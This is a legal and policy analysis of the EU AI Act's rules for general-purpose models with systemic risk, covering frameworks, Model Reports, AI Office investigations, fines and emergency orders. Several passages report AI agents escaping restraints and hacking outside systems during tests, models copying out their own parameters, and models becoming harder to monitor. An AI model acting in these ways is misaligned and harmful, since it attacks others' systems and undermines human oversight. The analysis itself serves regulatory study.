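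The Commission expressly requires a non-EU provider to appoint its representative before placing a model on the market. The deadline for the Article 53 documents is less explicit, but those duties apply to companies that place models on the market, so a missing document is a breach from the day the model is placed there. The Code of Practice sets a clearer deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must complete their documentation before release and keep it for ten years. They must also answer requests from downstream providers within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay.

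A copyright policy has to start well before release to be of much use. Under the Code, a signatory's web crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the parts of the site that crawlers should not access. A company that adopted this policy on launch day would already have trained its model on whatever its crawlers had collected.

### When a model's life begins

According to the Act's preamble, providers should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. The start of that lifecycle is hard to identify because developers often make new models by compressing, merging or imitating old ones. The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run and to include all the provider's later work on the model.

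Risk work should therefore continue throughout training and use. The Commission accepts lighter ongoing measures combined with more thorough ones at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". It does not list those decisions, but release is surely one, and giving a company's own staff wide access to a new model could reasonably be another.

The lifecycle starts before the extra duties do. In example A the gap is about three weeks, and the company could argue that it owes no risk assessment or special cybersecurity during that time. It would gain little from this argument, since it can't secure a data centre overnight and has known since January that the model will cross the threshold. Whether the Commission could enforce these duties before release is a separate question.

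The duty to report serious incidents may also matter before release. The Commission considers that it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying out its own parameters. The Code's safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, generally gives signatories five days to report such a breach after they learn that their model was involved. The AI Office could therefore hear about a model because something went wrong during its training.

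### The safety framework

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should assess systemic risk or how much risk is too much. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one approach in ten commitments. It also states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its legal duties.

A signatory first adopts a Safety and Security Framework, a document explaining how it manages systemic risk across its models. The Framework must cover:

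- when the company will run quick tests during development, for example after a set amount of training compute
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it needs at each level of risk
- when it expects to have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to release models, and how

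A company could apparently deal with outside influence by stating that there is none.

The division of responsibility matters because the people judging a model's safety may also want to launch it. One way for a provider to satisfy the Code includes appointing a senior executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

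The signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Suppose the company in example A has signed the Code but has no Framework yet. If it notifies the Commission on 22 January, it must confirm the Framework by 19 February, a few days before the model crosses the threshold and the Article 55 duties begin. It must give the AI Office the Framework by 26 February, months before the July release.

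The rule is harder to meet for the company in example B, which decides on 1 March to extend its training and wants to launch on 11 March. If it had signed the Code but had no Framework, it would have needed to confirm one by 25 February, before it decided to extend training. Even if it wrote and confirmed a Framework on 1 March, it could not launch until 15 March. A company that already has a Framework for earlier models would probably only need to update it.

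This two-week gap is the closest the Code comes to a waiting period, but the AI Office can't extend it or use it to block the launch. The Office might not even receive the Framework until about a week before release.

### The provider's own decision

Before release, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

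The analysis includes testing the model, which may involve trying to get past its safeguards or measuring how much better people perform a dangerous task with its help. The company must also estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It can express this estimate as a number, a range or just a label such as "moderate", according to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter.

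To decide what level of risk is acceptable, the company normally defines measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For cyberattacks, a company might set one tier at finding simple flaws in small programs and a higher one at breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The company must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss some of a model's abilities and users may find ways around its safeguards.

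The signatory commits to release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is a real restriction, but the signatory itself decides whether it has met it. The AI Office does not set the risk tiers or approve the result, so a signatory in a hurry could choose lenient tiers and then conclude that its model falls safely within them.

Outside evaluators provide some check on this. If none took part in testing the model, the signatory must show that one of the Code's exceptions applied. The Code restores part of the outside testing that legislators dropped from the Act in 2023, but only for companies that sign it, and those companies choose the evaluators. The European Commission has also said it will make allowances while outside evaluation develops, since evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

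### The Model Report

The Framework describes a company's general approach. The Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) covers a particular model and gives the AI Office much more to examine than the short notice under Article 52.

The signatory must describe how it built the model, how the model behaves and what safeguards it has. It must include all test results that help explain the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also compare the risks with and without safeguards, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. Most importantly, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

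The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the signatory places the model on the market. The signatory may send it up to 15 business days late, but only if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report "without delay". The interim report must give the signatory's reasons for going ahead and describe any developments that materially change the wider risks, such as a new training technique. It can leave out the full test results and the detailed description of the safeguards.

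The extension applies only to sending the report. The company must still finish its full risk assessment before release, so it gets no extra time to make the model safe. But the AI Office may not see the evidence behind the company's decision until about three weeks after release.

If the company in example A releases its model on Thursday 22 July 2027, the full sequence looks like this:

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the AI Office receives |
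|---|---|---|
| 8 January | The company settles its training plan | Nothing yet |
| 22 January | The company notifies the Commission | The compute estimate and the method behind it |
| 1 February | The large pre-training run begins | Nothing further |
| 19 February | Deadline for confirming the Framework | Nothing further |
| About 24 February | The model passes the threshold and the Article 55 duties begin | Nothing further |
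| 26 February | Deadline for sharing the Framework | The Framework |
| 22 July | The company releases the model after a full risk assessment | The Model Report, unless the company uses the extension |
| 12 August | Latest date under the extension | The full Model Report |

### Whether the provider can release the same day

A signatory may send the AI Office its Model Report and release the model later the same day, without waiting for a response. The Code sets no period for the Office to review the report and gives it no right to object to the release.

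The Model Report creates a duty to meet before release and a duty to notify the AI Office, but it imposes no waiting period. After receiving the report, the Office can ask for more test samples and raise concerns with the company, which may decide to postpone the launch. Since August 2026, the Office has also had formal powers to demand information and access to models.

Early delivery would help even without a waiting period, because properly reviewing a leading model's test results takes time. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter worried about the AI Office's capacity. In a statement published with the Code and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and urged the Commission to pay technical experts more.

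The Office may get even less warning of an upgrade. If a planned change, such as further training or access to new tools, undermines the original safety justification, the signatory must complete a new assessment and update the Model Report before making the change available. But it has five business days after confirming the update to share it with the Office, so if it confirms the update on launch day, customers could have the upgraded model for a week before the Office receives the update. The 15-day extension can also apply.

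Several releases can count as one model, so a well-known product launch may legally be an update to an existing model, in which case no Model Report is due on launch day.

### Who has to follow the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies for which the safety chapter may never matter. The chairs drafted that chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk.

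Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which commits it to the Framework and the Model Report. It must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objecting to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He has a point about the detail, since the Act itself does not require a document called a Model Report or set a 15-day extension for it. But Article 55 requires risk assessment and mitigation, and a company that rejects the Code must still show that it has done both.

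Signing the Code makes it easier for a provider to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the Act's duties still apply to them.

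The AI Office may learn less before release from a company that has not signed the Code of Practice. The company must still notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk and do the work that Article 55 requires, but it has not promised to share a Framework or to deliver a Model Report by launch day. The Commission expects such companies to report proactively on their measures, but its guidelines set no deadline. If a company did only the minimum, the Office might have little more than a compute estimate when the model came out.

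### Talking to the AI Office during training

The European Commission encourages informal cooperation during training, which a provider could use to find out whether the AI Office has doubts about its safeguards while they are still easy to change. Taking part is voluntary, and the Office's comments are not a decision on whether the provider may release the model.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office already uses technical compliance dialogues to help providers improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. These talks remain its first choice now that it has enforcement powers. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative".

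In the first year, the Commission presented cooperation as a way to get models onto the EU market without delay. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. This allowance ended in August 2026, but it suggests that the Office did not intend to use the talks to hold models back.

Companies have at least adjusted how they present their safety work. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. A company's own account is weak evidence that it changed a model or a launch date because of the Code.

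It is unclear whether the AI Office has ever caused a company to delay or change a release. Its talks with companies are largely private, and a company that postponed a launch after such talks might not say why.

In September 2026, Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the postponement followed fierce criticism of OpenAI, whose models had escaped their restraints and hacked commercial and government websites. Less than three weeks earlier, according to Cornelißen, a Commission spokesman had said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. European pressure may have contributed, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to wait, and the timing alone does not show that the AI Office influenced the decision.

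Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers research that links slower releases of language models in Europe to data protection rules, which are separate from the AI Act. A late launch in Europe therefore would not prove that the Act requires permission before release.

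## What the AI Office can do once a model is on the market

Before a model is released, the AI Office relies mainly on a short notice, the reports that signatories of the Code have promised, and what the company tells it in voluntary talks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, test a model, request that the provider change or withdraw it, and impose fines.

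The member states and the Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026) calls a "hybrid enforcement model" in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose AI models under Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

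### Who can prompt an investigation

The AI Office can investigate a model on its own initiative, and several outside parties can ask it to. A national market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs this for its own work. For example, an authority investigating a recruitment tool might suspect that the fault lies in the underlying model, which the authority has no power to examine.

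Companies that build on a model can complain directly. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites them to report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Ordinary users have no equivalent right. The Future of Life Institute suggests they could complain to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but acknowledges that this reading still needs confirmation.

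An alert from the scientific panel has a stronger effect because the AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request the documentation that a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It does not have to suspect a breach first. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own tasks.

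A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, what the Commission wants to know, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one for each request. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which contains the procedural rules, a provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes.

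The EU's courts have held in competition cases that the Commission can require a company to provide facts and documents but not to admit that it broke the law. The same limit probably applies under the AI Act. A provider would have to supply its test results, for instance, but could refuse to answer a question such as "Why did you fail to assess this risk properly?"

Mätzler reports that the AI Office called its first formal request a "Simple request for information", a phrase with a particular meaning in EU competition law. There, a company that ignores a simple request risks no fine, although it can be liable for a misleading answer. To compel an answer, the Commission must adopt a formal decision. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, and the Act's rules on fines cover failure to comply with any request. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs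 pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine. The Commission may therefore be giving providers a second chance that the Act does not require.

### Testing the model

Documents show what a provider has found out about its model and chosen to write down. To check this independently, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation on either of two grounds:

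- The Office wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- The Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

The AI Office must request information before it evaluates a model for compliance, but it can investigate systemic risk without a prior request. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, though it does not need the Board's agreement.

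The Commission then adopts a decision that tells the provider what access to give and by when. As with information requests, the law sets no standard period. The procedural rules allow several levels of access:

- use of the model through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends it requests
- the access that the provider's own employees have
- the source code
- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
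- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running

The level of access affects what the testers can find out. Through an ordinary API, they would see the model with its safeguards in place, much as customers do. With the weights, they could remove the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests and then measure what it can do.

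A provider may not impose technical restrictions on access that materially obstruct the evaluation, such as making the model so slow that the tests would take months. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train its model to do well on them.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly or select others through an open call. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. This may be unavoidable, because many of the best testers have worked for the companies they would examine. The experts must keep what they learn confidential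 and follow security procedures. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment.

### Three kinds of measure

If the Commission is dissatisfied with what it finds, it can request three kinds of measures under Article 93 of the AI Act, where "necessary and appropriate".

| What the Commission may request | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the summary of training content and the EU representative | None |
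| Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

If a provider hasn't published a summary of its training content, the Commission can request one without testing the model, because the breach is obvious from the provider's website. If the Commission believes the model helps people attack hospitals' computer systems and wants better safeguards, it must evaluate the model first.

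These two powers leave an odd gap. Compliance requests cover Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties on risk assessment, mitigation and cybersecurity. If a provider of a model with systemic risk protects its weights badly, the Commission cannot request better protection this way. It would have to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern, or fine the provider for breaching Article 55. The Commission can therefore request missing documentation more easily than better security. The drafters may have thought that only evidence from an evaluation could justify telling a company how to manage systemic risk.

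A request for withdrawal has fewer written conditions than a request for better safeguards, although it is far more drastic. Read literally, Article 93 would allow the Commission to seek the withdrawal of a general-purpose model without systemic risk, and to do so without first evaluating it. The general EU principle of proportionality limits this power, because the Commission would have to show that a milder measure would not work. That would be difficult if it had never tested the model. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models "in extreme cases and where necessary", as Cornelißen reported.

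The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so their meaning for models has to be inferred by analogy. Withdrawing a model would mean that the provider stops offering it to new customers, and recalling it would mean also disabling it for existing ones. A provider could do both quickly for a model that runs on its own servers, but it would have much less control over copies that users have downloaded.

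Providers also have procedural rights before the Commission requests a measure. According to recital 164 of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, these are the rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, except where the AI Act gives providers more specific ones. Under that article, an authority must state its exact grounds and give the company at least 10 working days to comment before it acts. In an urgent case, it may act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

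### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information, access or measures. These dialogues are more formal than the technical compliance dialogues it holds with providers year-round, because they belong to a particular case. The Office does not have to hold a structured dialogue, so a provider cannot insist on one to gain time.

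In a dialogue about measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. For example, it could promise to check the identity of customers who want the model's most advanced hacking abilities. If the Commission is satisfied, it can by decision make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by offering to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law. Settling lets the provider keep its model on the market and avoid a public finding against it, and the Commission gets a change within months instead of after years in court.

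Competition law expressly allows a fine for breaching binding commitments, but the AI Act is less clear. It allows fines for failing to comply with measures "requested under Article 93", and a commitment that the provider offered was not, strictly speaking, requested. The Commission could argue that this ground covers the breach anyway. Its procedural rules also allow it to reopen the case when a provider does not respect its commitments.

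### Whether a provider can refuse a "request"

The word "request" in Article 93 suggests that a provider may decline. The article does not expressly require the provider to comply, unlike Article 91, under which the provider "shall supply the information requested". The Future of Life Institute points out that a duty to comply can be derived from Article 53(3), which obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission.

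Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a requested measure. The recital on Springlex also says that the providers' duties should be "enforceable" through such requests. A request for measures is therefore binding in effect, so a provider could probably challenge one before the General Court, as it can challenge a formal decision, although no court has yet ruled on the point.

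The provider has to carry out any withdrawal, because the Commission cannot switch off a model on a company's servers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", normally an amount that grows with each day of refusal, but it neither authorises the Commission to impose one nor sets a maximum. If a provider paid a fine and kept selling the model, the Commission might have to start a second case to fine it again. Continuing to sell could conceivably be worthwhile if the model were very profitable, although few large companies would want to defy the Commission so openly. The Commission can also order urgent interim measures, which matter most for models that have not yet been released.

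### How large the fines can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a provider, intentionally or negligently, did one of four things:

- broke the relevant rules of the Act
- ignored a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- refused access for an evaluation

The maximum fine for each of the four is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

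| Annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |

The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15 per cent of a year's sales. Elsewhere in the Act, the lower figure applies to small companies, but Article 101 contains no such rule. It does require the Commission to keep the fine proportionate and to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

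Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover favours companies that are growing quickly. If a provider's sales rose from €5 billion one year to €20 billion the next, a fine in the second year could not exceed €150 million.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, of 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or deny access to a model. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 contains no lower tier and the Digital Omnibus did not add one. The penalties table in *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists those figures under Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information given to notified bodies or national authorities.

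For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, a 1 per cent ceiling would be €200 million, a third of the actual ceiling. The single ceiling also avoids giving a provider with something serious to hide a reason to refuse access and accept a smaller fine, as a lower tier would have done.

### From preliminary findings to a fine

To impose a fine, the Commission normally opens formal proceedings, although it can use its other powers without doing so. It must then send its preliminary findings to the provider and let the provider respond. The provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. The response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that contain only evidence, with a minimum font size and a maximum of 4,700 characters per page.

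After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see most of the unredacted file, and they may not share its contents with the provider. Neither they nor the provider may see the Commission's internal documents.

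The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step it takes, such as an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case spends in court. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. It can reopen them later if, for instance, the provider misled it or the model's risks have changed significantly.

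A provider has a better chance in court challenging a fine than challenging a classification. The EU's Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101, so the judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own, including a higher one.

### Example E: from a warning to a withdrawal

Suppose the company in example A released its model on 22 July 2027, and security researchers then found a way around its safeguards. On Monday 6 September, the scientific panel alerts the AI Office that the model can help people without special training break into the control systems of power grids.

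The Office must decide by 20 September whether to act. On 15 September the Commission requests the company's test results and an explanation of its safeguards, and gives it three weeks to answer. The company replies on time, on 6 October, that it has already blocked the method the researchers found.

The Office is not convinced this is enough. It consults the AI Board, and on 8 November the Commission orders the company to give two independent experts access to the weights within two weeks. The experts find several new ways around the safeguards. On 31 January 2028, they report that the danger is real and that the company's tests missed it.

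In February the Office holds a structured dialogue with the company, which offers to add another filter. The experts bypass a trial version within days, so the Commission does not accept the commitment. On 6 March it tells the company that it intends to request stronger safeguards and invites comments by 20 March. It makes the request on 27 March, with a deadline of 24 April.

The company improves its safeguards, but they fail too. After hearing the company again, the Commission requests on 22 May that it withdraw the model, and the company takes it off the market on 9 June.

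| Step | Time taken | Time limit in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to act on the alert | 9 days | Two weeks |
| Answering the information request | 3 weeks | None, so the Commission sets one |
| Consulting the Board and ordering access | About 5 weeks | None |
| Giving access to the model | 2 weeks | None, so the Commission sets one |
| Evaluating the model | 10 weeks | None |
| Holding the structured dialogue | About 5 weeks | None, and the dialogue is optional |
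| Hearing the company before each measure | 2 weeks for the first | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases |
| Improving the safeguards | 4 weeks | None, so the Commission sets one |
| Withdrawing the model | Under 3 weeks | None, so the Commission sets one |

The case takes about nine months from the alert to the withdrawal, and the company can sell the model throughout. Only the first deadline binds the AI Office, and the Office could meet it by deciding to do nothing. The minimum period for comments protects the company.

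The Commission could have moved faster. Article 93 does not require it to evaluate the model before requesting a restriction or withdrawal, so in September it could have asked the company to suspend sales while the experts worked. It would have needed good evidence, and the panel's alert might not have been enough. It could also have skipped the dialogue and set shorter deadlines. In an urgent case, it could have heard the company after making the request.

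If the company had refused to withdraw the model, the Commission could have opened proceedings for a fine. If the Commission had sent its preliminary findings on 3 July 2028, the company would have had until at least 24 July to reply. After that, the Commission's only deadline would have been the five-year limit. The model could have stayed on sale in the meantime unless the Commission ordered interim measures. Challenging the withdrawal request in the General Court would not by itself have suspended it.

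### Enforcement so far

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Two days after the first formal requests of 24 August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them to Euractiv. Some of the developers of the most advanced models had received questions about:

- cybersecurity and physical security, and in particular how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
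- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of their models after release

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separate questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

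In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report, covered the requests on 9 October. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission had said it would follow this sequence, using formal powers when talks are not enough.

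According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests, so the first case may be decided on that question rather than on how the companies managed the risk.

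As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any request for measures or any fine. Four months is too short to conclude much from this. Christoph suggests the Digital Services Act as the closest precedent. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that law in December 2023, against the social network X, and fined the company €120 million two years later. In their open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain are already calling on the Commission to follow up its requests to AI companies with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

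The AI Office may not have enough people to do this for several companies at once. The unit concerned has 36 staff, according to press reports. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, and Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. Requesting information takes little work, but reading the answers of a company that has tested its model for months takes much more, and an evaluation like the one in example E would occupy specialists for weeks. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and the Commission can bring in independent experts. But Christoph warns that there are even fewer outsiders qualified to evaluate the leading models than staff in the unit.

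## Unreleased models and releases that cannot be undone

The Commission's powers work best on a model that is on the EU market and that its provider can withdraw. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, so the Commission may first have to show that the Act covers a model in testing. A model that anyone can download raises the opposite problem, because its provider can't recall the copies.

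### Whether the Act covers a model before release

Article 2(8), reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, excludes from the Act any "research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. (Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including the company's own use.) The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exclusion. Under Recital 97, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, providers' duties should apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". A company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. Together, these provisions suggest that a company has no duties under the Act for a model it is still testing.

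The exclusions can't remove every duty before release, because Article 52(1) requires notice as soon as the company knows that a model will meet the systemic-risk condition, which is often before training. Removing every duty would leave this requirement without effect, a result the EU's courts avoid when interpreting a provision. Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.

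The provisions fit together best if the early duties depend on a plan to release. On this reading, a company that intends to sell a model in the EU must notify the Commission and work on the risks during development, but these duties end if it drops the plan. If it releases the model, the Commission can hold it responsible for what it failed to do earlier. Recital 97 supports this reading because its research exclusion does not affect the duty to comply once a model reaches the market. A company could reply that Article 2(8) is in the main text, while "always" appears only in the preamble, which cannot override an article.

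Even if a duty applies before release, the Commission may not be able to enforce it then. Its powers to demand information and access refer to "the provider" and "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A company that already sells other models in the EU is a provider of those models and would find it awkward to refuse a demand, but a company preparing its first model could dispute that either term applies.

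### Press reports of evaluations before release

In August 2026, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission can demand to evaluate models "before regional release", and that American laboratories face "pre-release review". The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 92 does not mention release. The Commission could argue that it may check compliance or investigate systemic risks after a company has notified it of a model and is still preparing to sell it, but the Act does not clearly grant this power.

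Article 92 also does not require a company to postpone its launch until the testers finish, although the word "review" suggests that it does. A ten-week evaluation like the one in example E could begin a week before release and end two months after it. The Next Web is right that the Commission can restrict access to the market, but the Commission has to decide to do so.

### Emergency orders

The clearest reference to stopping a release is in the Commission's procedural rules. Under Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The order has two conditions:

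- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
- There is a "prima facie" infringement, meaning that on a first look the provider appears to have broken the Act.

Read literally, the clause covers a first release, because "making available" means any supply on the EU market, including the first. The EU's market surveillance regulation uses almost the same phrase in a list of corrective measures that mentions withdrawal and recall separately, so the phrase probably isn't just another name for them. The clause can also cover further supply of a model already on sale. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, which covered the draft clause, describes it as a power to "effectively pull" a model.

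The condition about infringement matters most before a company's first release, because a company that has released nothing can break only the duties that apply before release. If the Commission is right that the early duties apply, a missing notification or risk assessment might be enough to meet the condition. If Article 2(8) excludes those duties, the company cannot infringe any duty until it releases a model, and the Commission could not block the release in advance.

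The Commission's authority to give itself this power is also doubtful. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its basis. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out arrangements and conditions for evaluations. Article 101(6), in the European Commission's text, covers arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither mentions interim measures, and the regulation's preamble does not explain them. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act may fill in the details of a law but not add essential elements. Keeping a company's main product out of the EU looks like more than a detail. Article 5(3) also applies before proceedings open, so it is hard to describe as an arrangement for those proceedings.

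The Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the EU's main regulation on competition procedure each have an article that expressly grants the power to order interim measures, but the AI Act has no such article.

The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care*, a competition case from 1980. The regulation then in force did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because its power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective. The Commission could make the same argument about Article 93, which lets it seek a model's restriction or withdrawal. The argument is reasonable for suspending sales of a model already on the market, but weaker for blocking a first release, because a model can be withdrawn or recalled only after the provider has supplied it.

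A company could raise all these points by challenging an order in the General Court. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to fine the company for the underlying infringement instead.

### Example F: a warning ten days before launch

Suppose the company in example A still plans to release its model on Thursday 22 July 2027. On Monday 12 July, an employee uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that the model can help beginners attack power grids, and that managers have cut short the risk assessment to keep the launch date.

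The Commission requests the test results by 16 July. The results support the employee's account, and on 20 July the Commission orders the company not to release the model in the EU. The Commission sees an apparent infringement because, in its view, the company has owed a risk assessment since the model crossed the compute threshold in February. The company argues that Article 2(8) still excludes the model and that the Commission had no power to adopt Article 5(3), but it postpones the launch while the General Court considers the case.

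Without the employee's report, the Office might have seen no evidence before launch day, when the Model Report is due. If the Commission had needed three more days, the company could have released the model first.

To stop a release with an emergency order, the Commission has to learn of the danger, find an apparent infringement and act in time. If it misses any of these steps, the release goes ahead. Under an approval scheme, the company would have to convince the authority first, and a slow authority would delay the launch. An emergency order also depends on a breach of the law, so a dangerous model whose provider had complied with the Act would be hard to block.

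### Models that a company keeps for its own use

A company can use a powerful model for a long time without supplying it to anyone. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

The European Commission regards a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that answers support requests from its developer's European customers, or screens job applicants in Paris, would probably meet this test. It is harder to say whether the test covers a model that only helps the developer's programmers.

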